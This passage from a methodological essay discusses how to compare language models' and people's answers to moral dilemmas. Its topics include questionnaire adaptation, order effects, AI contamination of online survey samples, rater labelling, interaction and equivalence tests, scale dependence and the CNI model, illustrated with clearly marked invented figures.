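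The borrowed data contained one usable treatment, the language of the questionnaire. Among people, approval of the lunch was 13 points higher in English than in Persian. If the earlier study assigned languages at random, giving the models the same dilemma many times in each language would have shown how much the effect of language differed between people and models. Instead, the size of the gap between people and models depends on which language group of people the reader picks for the comparison.

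Recruiting people alongside the models avoids most of these problems. Researchers can randomly assign participants to the same control and treatment prompts as the models, in the same weeks, and ask both the same background questions. Older data do have a growing advantage, because answers collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't have come from it. A good compromise is to repeat part of the old study with new participants. If their answers match the old ones, the rest of the borrowed data are probably still usable.

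### The same questionnaire or an adapted one?

Barabadi and colleagues kept the human questionnaire unchanged because they wanted a direct comparison. This has an obvious appeal. Every adaptation gives critics another explanation for the gap, and even a small change of format can matter to people. In the trolley dilemma with three options, 27% of participants chose to push, compared with 35% to 50% in the yes-or-no footbridge. (The participants differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

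But the same text can be a different task for models than for people. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested were biased towards the word "no", and people weren't. A yes-or-no question would then measure moral judgement in people, but a mixture of moral judgement and word bias in models. Researchers can reduce that bias by reversing the question, rotating the options or asking for free text, but then the models no longer answer the same questionnaire as people.

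The dispute is easier to settle by experiment than by argument. Researchers can give the original questionnaire to a random half of the participants and an adapted version to the other half, and give the model both versions many times. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Share choosing to push | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 42% |
| Model | 70% | 55% |
| Model minus people | 30 points | 13 points |

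Adapting the questionnaire shifted the model's answers by 15 points and people's by 2, so 17 points of the original 30-point gap depended on the format. The 30-point gap is worth reporting because it can be compared with earlier research. The 13-point gap is the better estimate of a moral difference, provided that the adaptation only removed biases and did not change the question. A study of a treatment would run the control and the treatment under both versions, with both people and the model, for a total of eight cells.

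Reusing existing human data makes three of the four cells in this table easy to fill. Only the cell for people answering the adapted version requires new participants, and a modest sample would show whether the adaptation changes their answers much.

Readers need to know how the human and AI procedures differed, however closely researchers matched them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines that covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they could use, their results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Since the checklist is designed for tests of ability, a study of moral dilemmas should also report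 the language, the order and number of dilemmas per session, the rules for exclusions and refusals, the payment, and the dates.

### One dilemma after another

People usually answer several dilemmas in a row, while a model often gets a fresh conversation for each, as in Garcia and colleagues' study. An earlier dilemma could therefore influence a person's later answers, an effect called carry-over, but not a model's.

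There is good evidence that carry-over affects moral judgement. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (2018) describes a "transfer effect", in which one scenario brings a principle to mind and people then apply it to the next. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), order effects are widespread in moral decisions, and people often judge one or both dilemmas in a pair differently depending on which they read first. Some philosophers take this as evidence that people revise their moral opinions to be consistent, though *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) questions how much the studies support that. If people do revise their opinions this way, a model in a fresh conversation is missing an influence on the human answers, because it has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

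Carry-over doesn't always appear. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) put an unrelated, non-moral item between the switch and footbridge dilemmas, counterbalanced the order of the dilemmas, and found no order effect. The study may have missed a small effect, but adding a filler item is an easy precaution.

The problem can also extend to later sessions. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (2017), participants answered faster and rated utilitarian solutions less acceptable in a second session than in the first. A researcher who gave everyone the control in one session and the treatment in the next could mistake the lower ratings for a treatment effect.

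Suppose that 80% of people flip the switch if they read that dilemma first, and 66% do if they have just read the footbridge dilemma (invented figures). With half of the participants in each order, the human average is 73%. A model that flips the switch in 80% of fresh conversations would seem 7 points more utilitarian than people, although people who read that dilemma first flip it at the same rate.

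The simplest way to match people to the models is to use each person's first answer. If 1,200 people answer 12 dilemmas in random order, about 100 will start with each dilemma, and researchers can compare those answers with the model's answers in fresh conversations. They can also compare people's later answers with the first ones to measure carry-over from earlier dilemmas.

Researchers can also give the model a human-style session. For each participant, they open one conversation and present the same dilemmas in the same order, leaving the model's earlier answers in view. They then compare complete sessions across the two groups. The match is still imperfect because the model has every earlier word in its prompt, while a person remembers only the gist. Answers within one conversation can also influence each other, so the conversation, like a participant, becomes the unit of analysis.

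It is easy to run the model both in fresh conversations and in sessions. If the results are similar, the model shows little carry-over, though people still may. In either design, each participant should see only one condition.

### Attention checks and refusals

Researchers often exclude participants who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, because they probably haven't read the text. That reason doesn't usually apply to a model's refusals. When a model refuses to answer the footbridge dilemma, the refusal is usually a response to what the text describes, so it is itself a result.

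A model's refusal is like a participant skipping the question or giving up. Researchers can give people the option of not choosing and report how many take it. For a model, a factual question about the dilemma is closer to an attention check than a refusal is. Garcia and colleagues dropped answers such as "it depends", whether they came from people or models.

Attention checks should come before the treatment. If the treatment makes the text longer, a check placed after it may exclude more people in that condition, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable.

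### Participants who ask a chatbot

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person gave the answers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that AI agents, programs that can complete a survey on their own, now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. People can also fill in the survey themselves and ask a chatbot for help. Either way, some of the answers a study counts as human may come from models.

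Recent estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers measured different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for suspicious copying and pasting and for participants who admitted using AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used tests designed to catch AI agents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) also searched for agents, among 5,200 respondents.

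Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed the behaviour more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and matched them to 712,930 submissions. The other large platform in these studies is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

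| Study | Sign of AI use | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Pasted or admitted AI answers | 8% of participants | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed a test for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Detected as an agent | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1% of submissions | |

The platform matters a great deal. The 6% failure rate on Prolific is less alarming given that 2.4% of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person also failed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some tests were useless for this purpose because more than 16% of real people failed them.

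Two of the people behind Gordon and colleagues' study work for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, but Sehgal and colleagues also found low rates on Prolific. Their figure may be too low because they could see only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the people who shared their histories used another AI service more than once a month. It may also be too high because they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who may ask for help more often than others do.

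Participants may use AI help even on multiple-choice dilemmas. Over half of the submissions with AI help involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and over half involved subjective matters such as attitudes. Five percent of the workers were responsible for 64% of the submissions with AI help.

A little algebra shows what this does to a comparison. Let *q* be the share of supposedly human answers that come from AI. The treatment effect that researchers observe in "people" is then

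(1 − *q*) × effect in people + *q* × effect in AI answers.

If the AI answers change with the treatment just as the tested model's answers do, the observed difference in effects is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *q*). A true difference of 10 points, as in the invented footbridge experiment, would shrink to 9.9 points with *q* at 1% and to 9.2 points at 8%. At 84%, only 1.6 points would be left, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that people and models react alike.

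If the AI answers ignore the treatment, however, the effect in people shrinks and the effect difference can grow. With *q* at 8%, the human effect would fall from 10 points to 9.2 while the model's stayed at 20, so the difference would grow from 10 points to 10.8. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which matches the formula for this case.

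Zhang and colleagues saw such a distortion in a moral judgement. They asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspected AI responses, the online average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person one. (People who use AI for surveys presumably also find it more acceptable, so the excess need not be the AI's "opinion".)

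It is hard to prevent participants from using AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it and flagged none of them, compared with 4 of 50 who weren't asked, but these numbers are too small to show that asking works. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers there were one word long or irrelevant. The threat of losing pay doesn't seem to deter participants. In all 60 cases where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that a study prohibited AI and had a payment decision, the worker was paid.

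Text detectors offer limited protection against participants using AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors recognised crude AI use, but their accuracy fell towards chance when an agent imitated a particular respondent. Checks on how someone fills in the survey are more promising. These include measuring typing rhythm and testing whether the respondent follows an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Researchers should first try these checks on people in person, set the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded answers.

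### When people rate the answers

Some studies recruit people to judge moral answers instead of giving their own. In the main part of their study, Garcia and colleagues showed 230 people answers written by earlier participants and by two GPT-3.5 models. For each answer, the raters guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the judgement and with its justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71% of the time for the newer model's set.

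Raters agreed less with answers that they believed came from AI, whoever had written them. Yet when Garcia and colleagues compared answers by their actual source, raters agreed more with the models than with the humans in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. These results don't necessarily mean that people like AI's moral judgements until they learn their source.

The study can't establish that, because nobody assigned the raters' beliefs about who wrote each answer. A rater who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. The wording of an answer can also influence both whether raters agree with it and who they think wrote it. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", predicted disagreement, and raters sometimes took them as a sign of AI.

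Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the answers use such language, and that 70% of raters attribute these answers to AI and 40% agree with them. For the other answers, 30% of raters attribute them to AI and 60% agree. Suppose also that within each set of answers, raters' beliefs about the source don't affect whether they agree. Agreement is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46% for answers attributed to AI and 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54% for the rest. The apparent 8-point bias against AI comes entirely from the wording of the answers.

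Showing each answer to many raters would help, because researchers could compare people who read the same text but disagreed about who wrote it. Garcia and colleagues gave each answer to only one rater (77 people with 46 answers each cover all 3,542 in the first set). Even with many raters per answer, a rater's dislike of an answer could still cause their belief about who wrote it.

Randomising the source label solves both problems. A computer randomly chooses whether a rater sees "a person wrote this" or "an AI wrote this" above the same text, so neither the wording nor the rater's opinion can determine the label. Betley and colleagues used the same idea with AI graders when they put different models' names on answers from a single model. If researchers apply both labels to answers from both sources, they can also separate the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the text.

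Garcia and colleagues cite research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which raters preferred AI texts. Revealing the sources narrowed the gap but did not change ratings of the AI texts, so the labels seem to have raised ratings of the human texts. A study that labelled only AI answers would not have detected this effect.

Other experiments vary who acts in the story, not who wrote the answer. Barabadi and colleagues mention one in which people judged pushing the man off the footbridge to be wrong whether a human or an AI did it. This tests how people judge conduct, but they might still discount a moral opinion because an AI wrote it.

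Randomising the label measures the effect of being told who wrote an answer, which equals the effect of believing it only if raters trust the label. Researchers should therefore ask raters at the end who they thought had written the answers. False labels deceive raters, who are entitled to an explanation afterwards. Researchers can avoid deception by revealing the true author to a random half of the raters and saying nothing to the others, although those who see no label will still guess who the author is.

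## When is a treatment effect in models the same as the effect in people?

Even when the procedures match, finding a significant effect in only people or only the model when each is tested separately doesn't show that the treatment affects them differently. Separate tests couldn't establish a difference between Powdthavee's ambiguous and explicit dilemmas for the same reason. Suppose the invented footbridge experiment had 150 people and 100 runs of the model in each condition.

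| | Control | Treatment | Effect | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 5.7 | .08 |
| Model | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 5.5 | < .001 |
| Effect difference | | | 10 points | 7.9 | .21 |

The added sentence had a significant effect on the model's answers at the .05 level, but not on people's. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −6 to 26 points, so the sentence might have moved people's answers slightly more than the model's.

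Statisticians call the effect difference an interaction, because the effect of the treatment depends on who is answering. A regression can test it directly:

P(push) = 0.40 + 0.10*T* + 0.30*M* + 0.10*TM*,

where *T* is 1 in the treatment and *M* is 1 for the model. The last coefficient is the effect difference, and a claim that people and models react differently depends on its *p*-value.

Extra runs of the model help only a little, because the uncertainty about people remains. With unlimited runs, the interval would still be −1 to 21 points. The researcher would need about 385 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect difference of 10 points. (This covers one dilemma in one wording, and a wider claim needs more of both.)

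### Showing that two effects are alike

A *p*-value of .21 doesn't show that the effects are the same, either. Researchers need an equivalence test to show that. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference between the effects that they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

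With a margin of 10 points, the invented experiment fails the equivalence test because its 90% interval, −3 to 23, extends past 10. The interval also includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the effects differ either.

Showing that the effects in models and people are similar takes many participants. If the true difference between the effects were zero and the model's runs were unlimited, an 80% chance of passing the similarity test would take about 420 people per condition with a margin of 10 points and 1,680 with a margin of 5. Because a wider margin is easier to meet, researchers may be tempted to choose one after seeing the data, which preregistering the margin prevents.

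### When points and log-odds disagree

The size of an effect difference also depends on the scale. In this invented example, people's answers change more in percentage points, but the model's change more in log-odds:

| | Control | Treatment | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| Model | 90% | 96% | 6 | 0.98 |

The model favors pushing in 90% of its answers without the treatment, so a ceiling effect limits any increase to 10 points. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same change in points counts for more there. Among people, the share who didn't push fell by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, while in the model's answers it fell by more than half, from 10% to 4%.

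A company that wants to know how many users would get different advice should use percentage points. Log-odds suit a claim about how strongly a treatment acts on a respondent already close to the limit, but only if equally strong treatments change the log-odds by the same amount from every starting level. An experiment with only two conditions can't test that assumption, so it is best to report both scales.

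Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. If a treatment raises the share in people and lowers it in the model, the two effects have opposite signs whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds.

*Principled Under Pressure* contains an example of scale dependence. Moral reasoning brought Llama-3.1-8B's actions closer to its own judgement whether or not the model had an incentive to do wrong. By the study's preregistered rule, reasoning reduced the part of the wrongdoing that the incentive caused. But a ratio calculated afterwards suggests a simpler explanation, that reasoning may have cut wrongdoing by the same proportion with and without the incentive. Wrongdoing after moral reasoning was 30% of its level after the filler task when the model had the incentive, and 32% when it didn't.

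Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing dilemmas on which both people and the model start near the middle. They should choose these dilemmas in a pilot and then collect new control answers. Some dilemmas will look moderate in the pilot only by chance, and if researchers reuse the pilot answers as the control, later answers that move back towards the extremes will look like a treatment effect.

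### Do models amplify human biases?

A model amplifies a human bias when people have the bias and the model shows a larger effect in the same direction. Cheung and colleagues found this for omission bias, which people showed and the models showed more strongly. The models' bias towards answering "no" doesn't count as amplification, because people had no such bias.

Whether a model amplifies or weakens a human bias also depends on the scale. Using the invented figures, suppose a biasing phrase moved people from 50% to 60% and the model from 90% to 96%. The model's shift would be larger than people's in log-odds but smaller in percentage points.

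Uniform answers can also make a model look more biased than people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changes the context of a scenario and measures how far preferences shift. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, spelling out the consequences shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. The study calls such models "hyper-utilitarian". Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also caused complete reversals in models from the GPT-4 and Claude families, which the study describes as hypersensitivity.

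A moderate shift among people can consist of complete reversals by a few of them. If the added text changes the minds of 20 people in 100, the share of people giving a particular answer shifts by 20 points. A model that gives the same answer in every run and reacts like one of those 20 people would shift by 100 points. Averaging over many scenarios gives a fairer comparison, because a model that reverses its answer in a fifth of the scenarios also has an average shift of 20 points.

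### A deadline that only people feel

Some treatments act on people but can only be described to a model. Time pressure takes away a person's chance to think, and mental load, such as having to remember a number, takes up part of their attention. Telling a model about a deadline has neither effect on it.

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, participants gave the utilitarian answer in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after a forced delay. The difference wasn't significant, and neither was the effect of mental load, which was slightly in the opposite direction. Each participant's score is a share of four dilemmas, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. With 543 and 559 participants in the two time conditions, the 90% confidence interval for the time-pressure effect is no wider than −2 to 8 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test against zero with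 a margin of 10 points.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce a different time-pressure effect, on judgements about broken rules. In a typical case, shoes are banned in a flat to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, and someone with filthy bare feet does the opposite.

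In an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people had to answer either within 4 seconds or after at least 15. Violating a rule's text raised the share of people who said the rule was broken, by 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay. Violating the rule's purpose raised that share by 39 points under time pressure and 24 after the delay. With more time, people relied more on the text and less on the purpose.

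The models got a reminder instead, either that they would have only 4 seconds or that they must reflect for 15. They answered with a single token in both conditions, so the reminder gave them no more or less time to process the case. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant effect, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did:

| Said the rule was broken | "4 seconds" | "15 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
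| Gemini, only the text broken | 54% | 70% |
| Claude, only the text broken | 89% | 98% |
| Gemini, only the purpose broken | 46% | 49% |
| Claude, only the purpose broken | 18% | 24% |

Both models relied more on the text in the delayed condition, as people did. But Claude also judged purpose-only cases more strictly there, which is the opposite of the human pattern. (The first two rows are another case of scale dependence. Gemini's change is larger in points, 16 against 9, and Claude's is larger in log-odds, 1.80 against 0.69.)

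In addition to running separate tests, Nunes and colleagues analysed people and all four models together and found that the effect of the condition differed significantly between these five groups. This joint test doesn't show which models differed from people.

The human treatment also involved more than a delay. People in the delayed condition had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, but the researchers left this step out for the models because writing reasons could have changed their answers. People saw four scenarios in the delayed condition and eight in the other, but a coding mistake reversed these numbers for the models.

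When the researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced both parts of the human pattern. Across the models, changing the system prompt or the answer scale altered the effects of the time reminder much more than it altered the effects of text and purpose.

A model treated as a respondent in its own right has good reason to ignore a four-second deadline that doesn't affect it, and Nunes and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of competence. But if the model is standing in for hurried people, the deadline should change its answers as it would change theirs. A null result can therefore be a success or a failure depending on the model's role, which the researcher has to specify in advance.

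One solution is to give the same reminder to participants with unlimited time, so that people and models both receive only a sentence. Another is to vary the model's reasoning setting, as Madur did, which changes how much it processes. Nunes and colleagues also tried this and found that most models' judgements didn't change detectably. However, GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 relied more on purpose at higher settings, whereas people with more time had relied more on text. Varying the reasoning setting still isn't the same as limiting people's time, since people under time pressure may also feel stressed or misread the question.

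This problem can arise even in a study without a time-pressure treatment. *ABHBench* (2026) tests models on the moral choices in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, and pauses the game's countdown while the model answers. Players chose the morally sound action more often under time pressure, so comparing the models' answers with players' choices in timed scenes would confound the effect of time pressure with the difference between models and people.

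### Two options or four

Adding options to a dilemma is a treatment that people and models can both receive in full. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 307 dilemmas with two options each. About half came from film plots, and the rest described conflicts that an AI system might face. The four-option condition added a compromise that keeps something from both sides and a "reframed" option that changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out.

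The researchers recruited 31 participants, with separate groups for two and four options. Five people judged each dilemma in each condition, and the researchers took the majority choice. The 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each dilemma under five differently worded prompts with the options shuffled, and the researchers again took the majority choice.

People had written the new options for 164 of the dilemmas and GPT-5 for the other 143. This turned out to matter a great deal:

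| Dilemmas in which a new option won | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| New options written by people | 60% | 41% |
| New options written by GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |
| All 307 dilemmas | 61% | 60% |

The models chose the new options less often than people did when people had written them, and more often when GPT-5 had. These differences nearly cancel in the last row, a weighted average of the other two, so people and models look almost identical there. Every model chose GPT-5's options more often, so the gap can't be due only to GPT-5 favoring its own work. The models may favor machine-written text, GPT-5's options may have been better, or the two sets of dilemmas may have differed. Having people and GPT-5 both write options for every dilemma would separate the effect of who wrote the options from the effect of the dilemmas.

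Choi and colleagues also report that people and models agreed more on the new options than on the original ones. When people chose a new option, the models also chose it about 67% of the time. When people chose an original option, the models matched them 50% of the time. But the models chose new options in 60% of all dilemmas, so even if their answers were unrelated to people's, they would have matched 60% of the time on new options and 40% on original ones. Compared with that baseline, agreement was no stronger on the new options.

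None of these figures is a treatment effect, because nobody in the two-option condition could choose an option that wasn't there. The researchers need an outcome that exists in both conditions. Choi and colleagues used the values behind the chosen options, such as wisdom or freedom, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified. The table shows how the share of each value changed when the options increased from two to four:

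| Change in percentage points | People | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom, film dilemmas | +5.8 | +5.2 to +8.6 |
| Freedom, film dilemmas | −0.8 | −7.5 to −4.4 |
| Wisdom, AI dilemmas | +1.2 | +2.2 to +5.4 |
| Freedom, AI dilemmas | +4.5 | −0.3 to +2.4 |

The extra options made wisdom more common in both people's and models' answers, but freedom declined much more in the models' answers to the film dilemmas than in people's. These differences are suggestive at best, because each condition had different participants, and so few that a handful with strong views about freedom could have shifted the human figures.

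The instructions differed as well. People picked the option they considered most appropriate, while the models were also told to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. The last two criteria favour a compromise. With a neutral prompt, which matches the human procedure better, all 12 retested models chose the new options less often, by 1 to 13 points.

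A simpler outcome is whether people still choose the original action. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci in which the option of sacrificing oneself made people much less willing to divert the trolley onto someone else. Both conditions include the option to divert the trolley, so researchers could measure the same effect in models.

### Three ways to become more utilitarian

Two effects of the same size can have different causes. The utilitarian answer to the footbridge dilemma favours the better total outcome, breaks a rule against harm and requires action. A treatment could make this answer more common by increasing concern for outcomes, weakening respect for the rule or reducing reluctance to act. People with high levels of psychopathy tend to give more utilitarian answers, and weaker respect for the rule is a more plausible explanation for this than greater concern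 for outcomes.

The CNI model separates these influences. It is a statistical model of people's answers, and Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, reviewed 67 studies that used it, with 16,532 participants. Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one set, the director of a hospital must decide what to do about a student with a contagious virus and a weak immune system:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
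|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids the act | Give her a drug that stops a deadly virus from spreading but will kill her | Give her a drug that stops a virus causing cramps but will kill her |
| A norm requires the act | Fly her home to save her life, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes cramps | Fly her home to save her life, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus |

The model is a decision tree. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, it is inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise. Multiplying along each branch and adding the branches that end in action gives the probability of acting in each version:

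Forbidden, more good than harm: *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Forbidden, more harm than good: (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Required, more good than harm: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Required, more harm than good: (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

If *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6, the last branch is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, so respondents act in 44%, 14%, 79% and 49% of cases. A researcher who saw only these shares could calculate *C*, *N* and *I* from them. *C* is 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30, and also 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30. If the two subtractions gave very different results in real data, the tree would describe the answers poorly. *N* is (0.49 − 0.14) / 0.7 = 0.5, and *I* is 1 − 0.14 / (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.6.

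Now suppose that a treatment raises the 44% to 51%. The forbidden act that does more good than harm has the same structure as the footbridge dilemma, and a study with only that version couldn't tell these three explanations apart:

| Probability of acting | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treatment | 44% | 14% | 79% | 49% |
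| *C* rises to 0.39 | 51% | 12% | 82% | 43% |
| *N* falls to 0.25 | 51% | 21% | 69% | 39% |
| *I* falls to 0.40 | 51% | 21% | 86% | 56% |

A treatment can also have opposing effects that cancel out. Gawronski and Ng found that people followed norms less when they said what they would do than when they judged what was acceptable, but were also more reluctant to act. In a trolley dilemma, following norms less makes utilitarian answers more common, while reluctance to act makes them rarer, so changing the question can appear to have no effect.

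Other treatments affect a single parameter. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* traces the effect of reflecting on reasons to *N*. Researchers could ask a model to give reasons before it chooses and check whether *N* changes there too.

Gawronski and Ng stress that the parameters describe patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them. This makes the CNI model suitable for language models, because researchers don't have to assume that a language model with a high *C* weighs consequences as a person does. If the same parameter changes in people and language models, their answers have changed in the same pattern, but the processes behind the change may still differ.

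### Why groups accept more harm

Human groups, like the groups of models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested, accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do. A 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues fitted the CNI model to the answers of individuals and groups. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, the study found that human groups paid more attention to consequences (*C*), while their respect for norms and reluctance to act didn't change.

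Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the four types of CNI dilemma too. But they again used acceptability ratings, compared Group with Solo within each type, and reported no estimates of *C*, *N* or *I*. Pooled over all six models, ratings rose significantly only for required acts that do more good than harm (by 0.33 log-odds, *p* = .045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as a rise in *C* with no change in *N* or *I*, much as in people.

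The decision tree doesn't support that reading. A rise in *C* should also make forbidden acts more common when they do more good than harm, and in the worked example their share rises by 7 points, compared with 3 for required acts. A significant result for only one of the four types also doesn't show that the other three did not change.

The results for individual models are even harder to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as more willing to break a norm when the benefit is high, and QwQ as more focused on the total outcome in every type of dilemma. But they report both models' coefficients as utilitarian increases, although GPT-4.1's is positive (0.43) and QwQ's is negative (−0.36). They also write that groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to the worst outcomes in a type of dilemma they define as having the best outcome.

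A separate questionnaire suggests that models accept harm more in groups. Five of the six agreed significantly more with statements that endorse harming some people to help others. None agreed significantly more with statements about equal concern for everyone, and three agreed significantly less, although the text reports an overall increase in impartiality. This looks more like a fall in *N* than a rise in *C*, but the questionnaire measured agreement with general statements, not choices in the four types of dilemma.

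Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the shift has different causes in models and people. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. To test it, researchers would have to ask people and models for yes-or-no decisions on the same CNI dilemmas, alone and after a discussion, and estimate all three parameters in each of the four cells. They could then check whether *C* rises by the same amount in both and whether *N* falls only in the models. Ceiling effects could still occur, because if a model's *C* is close to 1, nearly all its answers follow the consequences and too few are left to estimate *N* or *I*.
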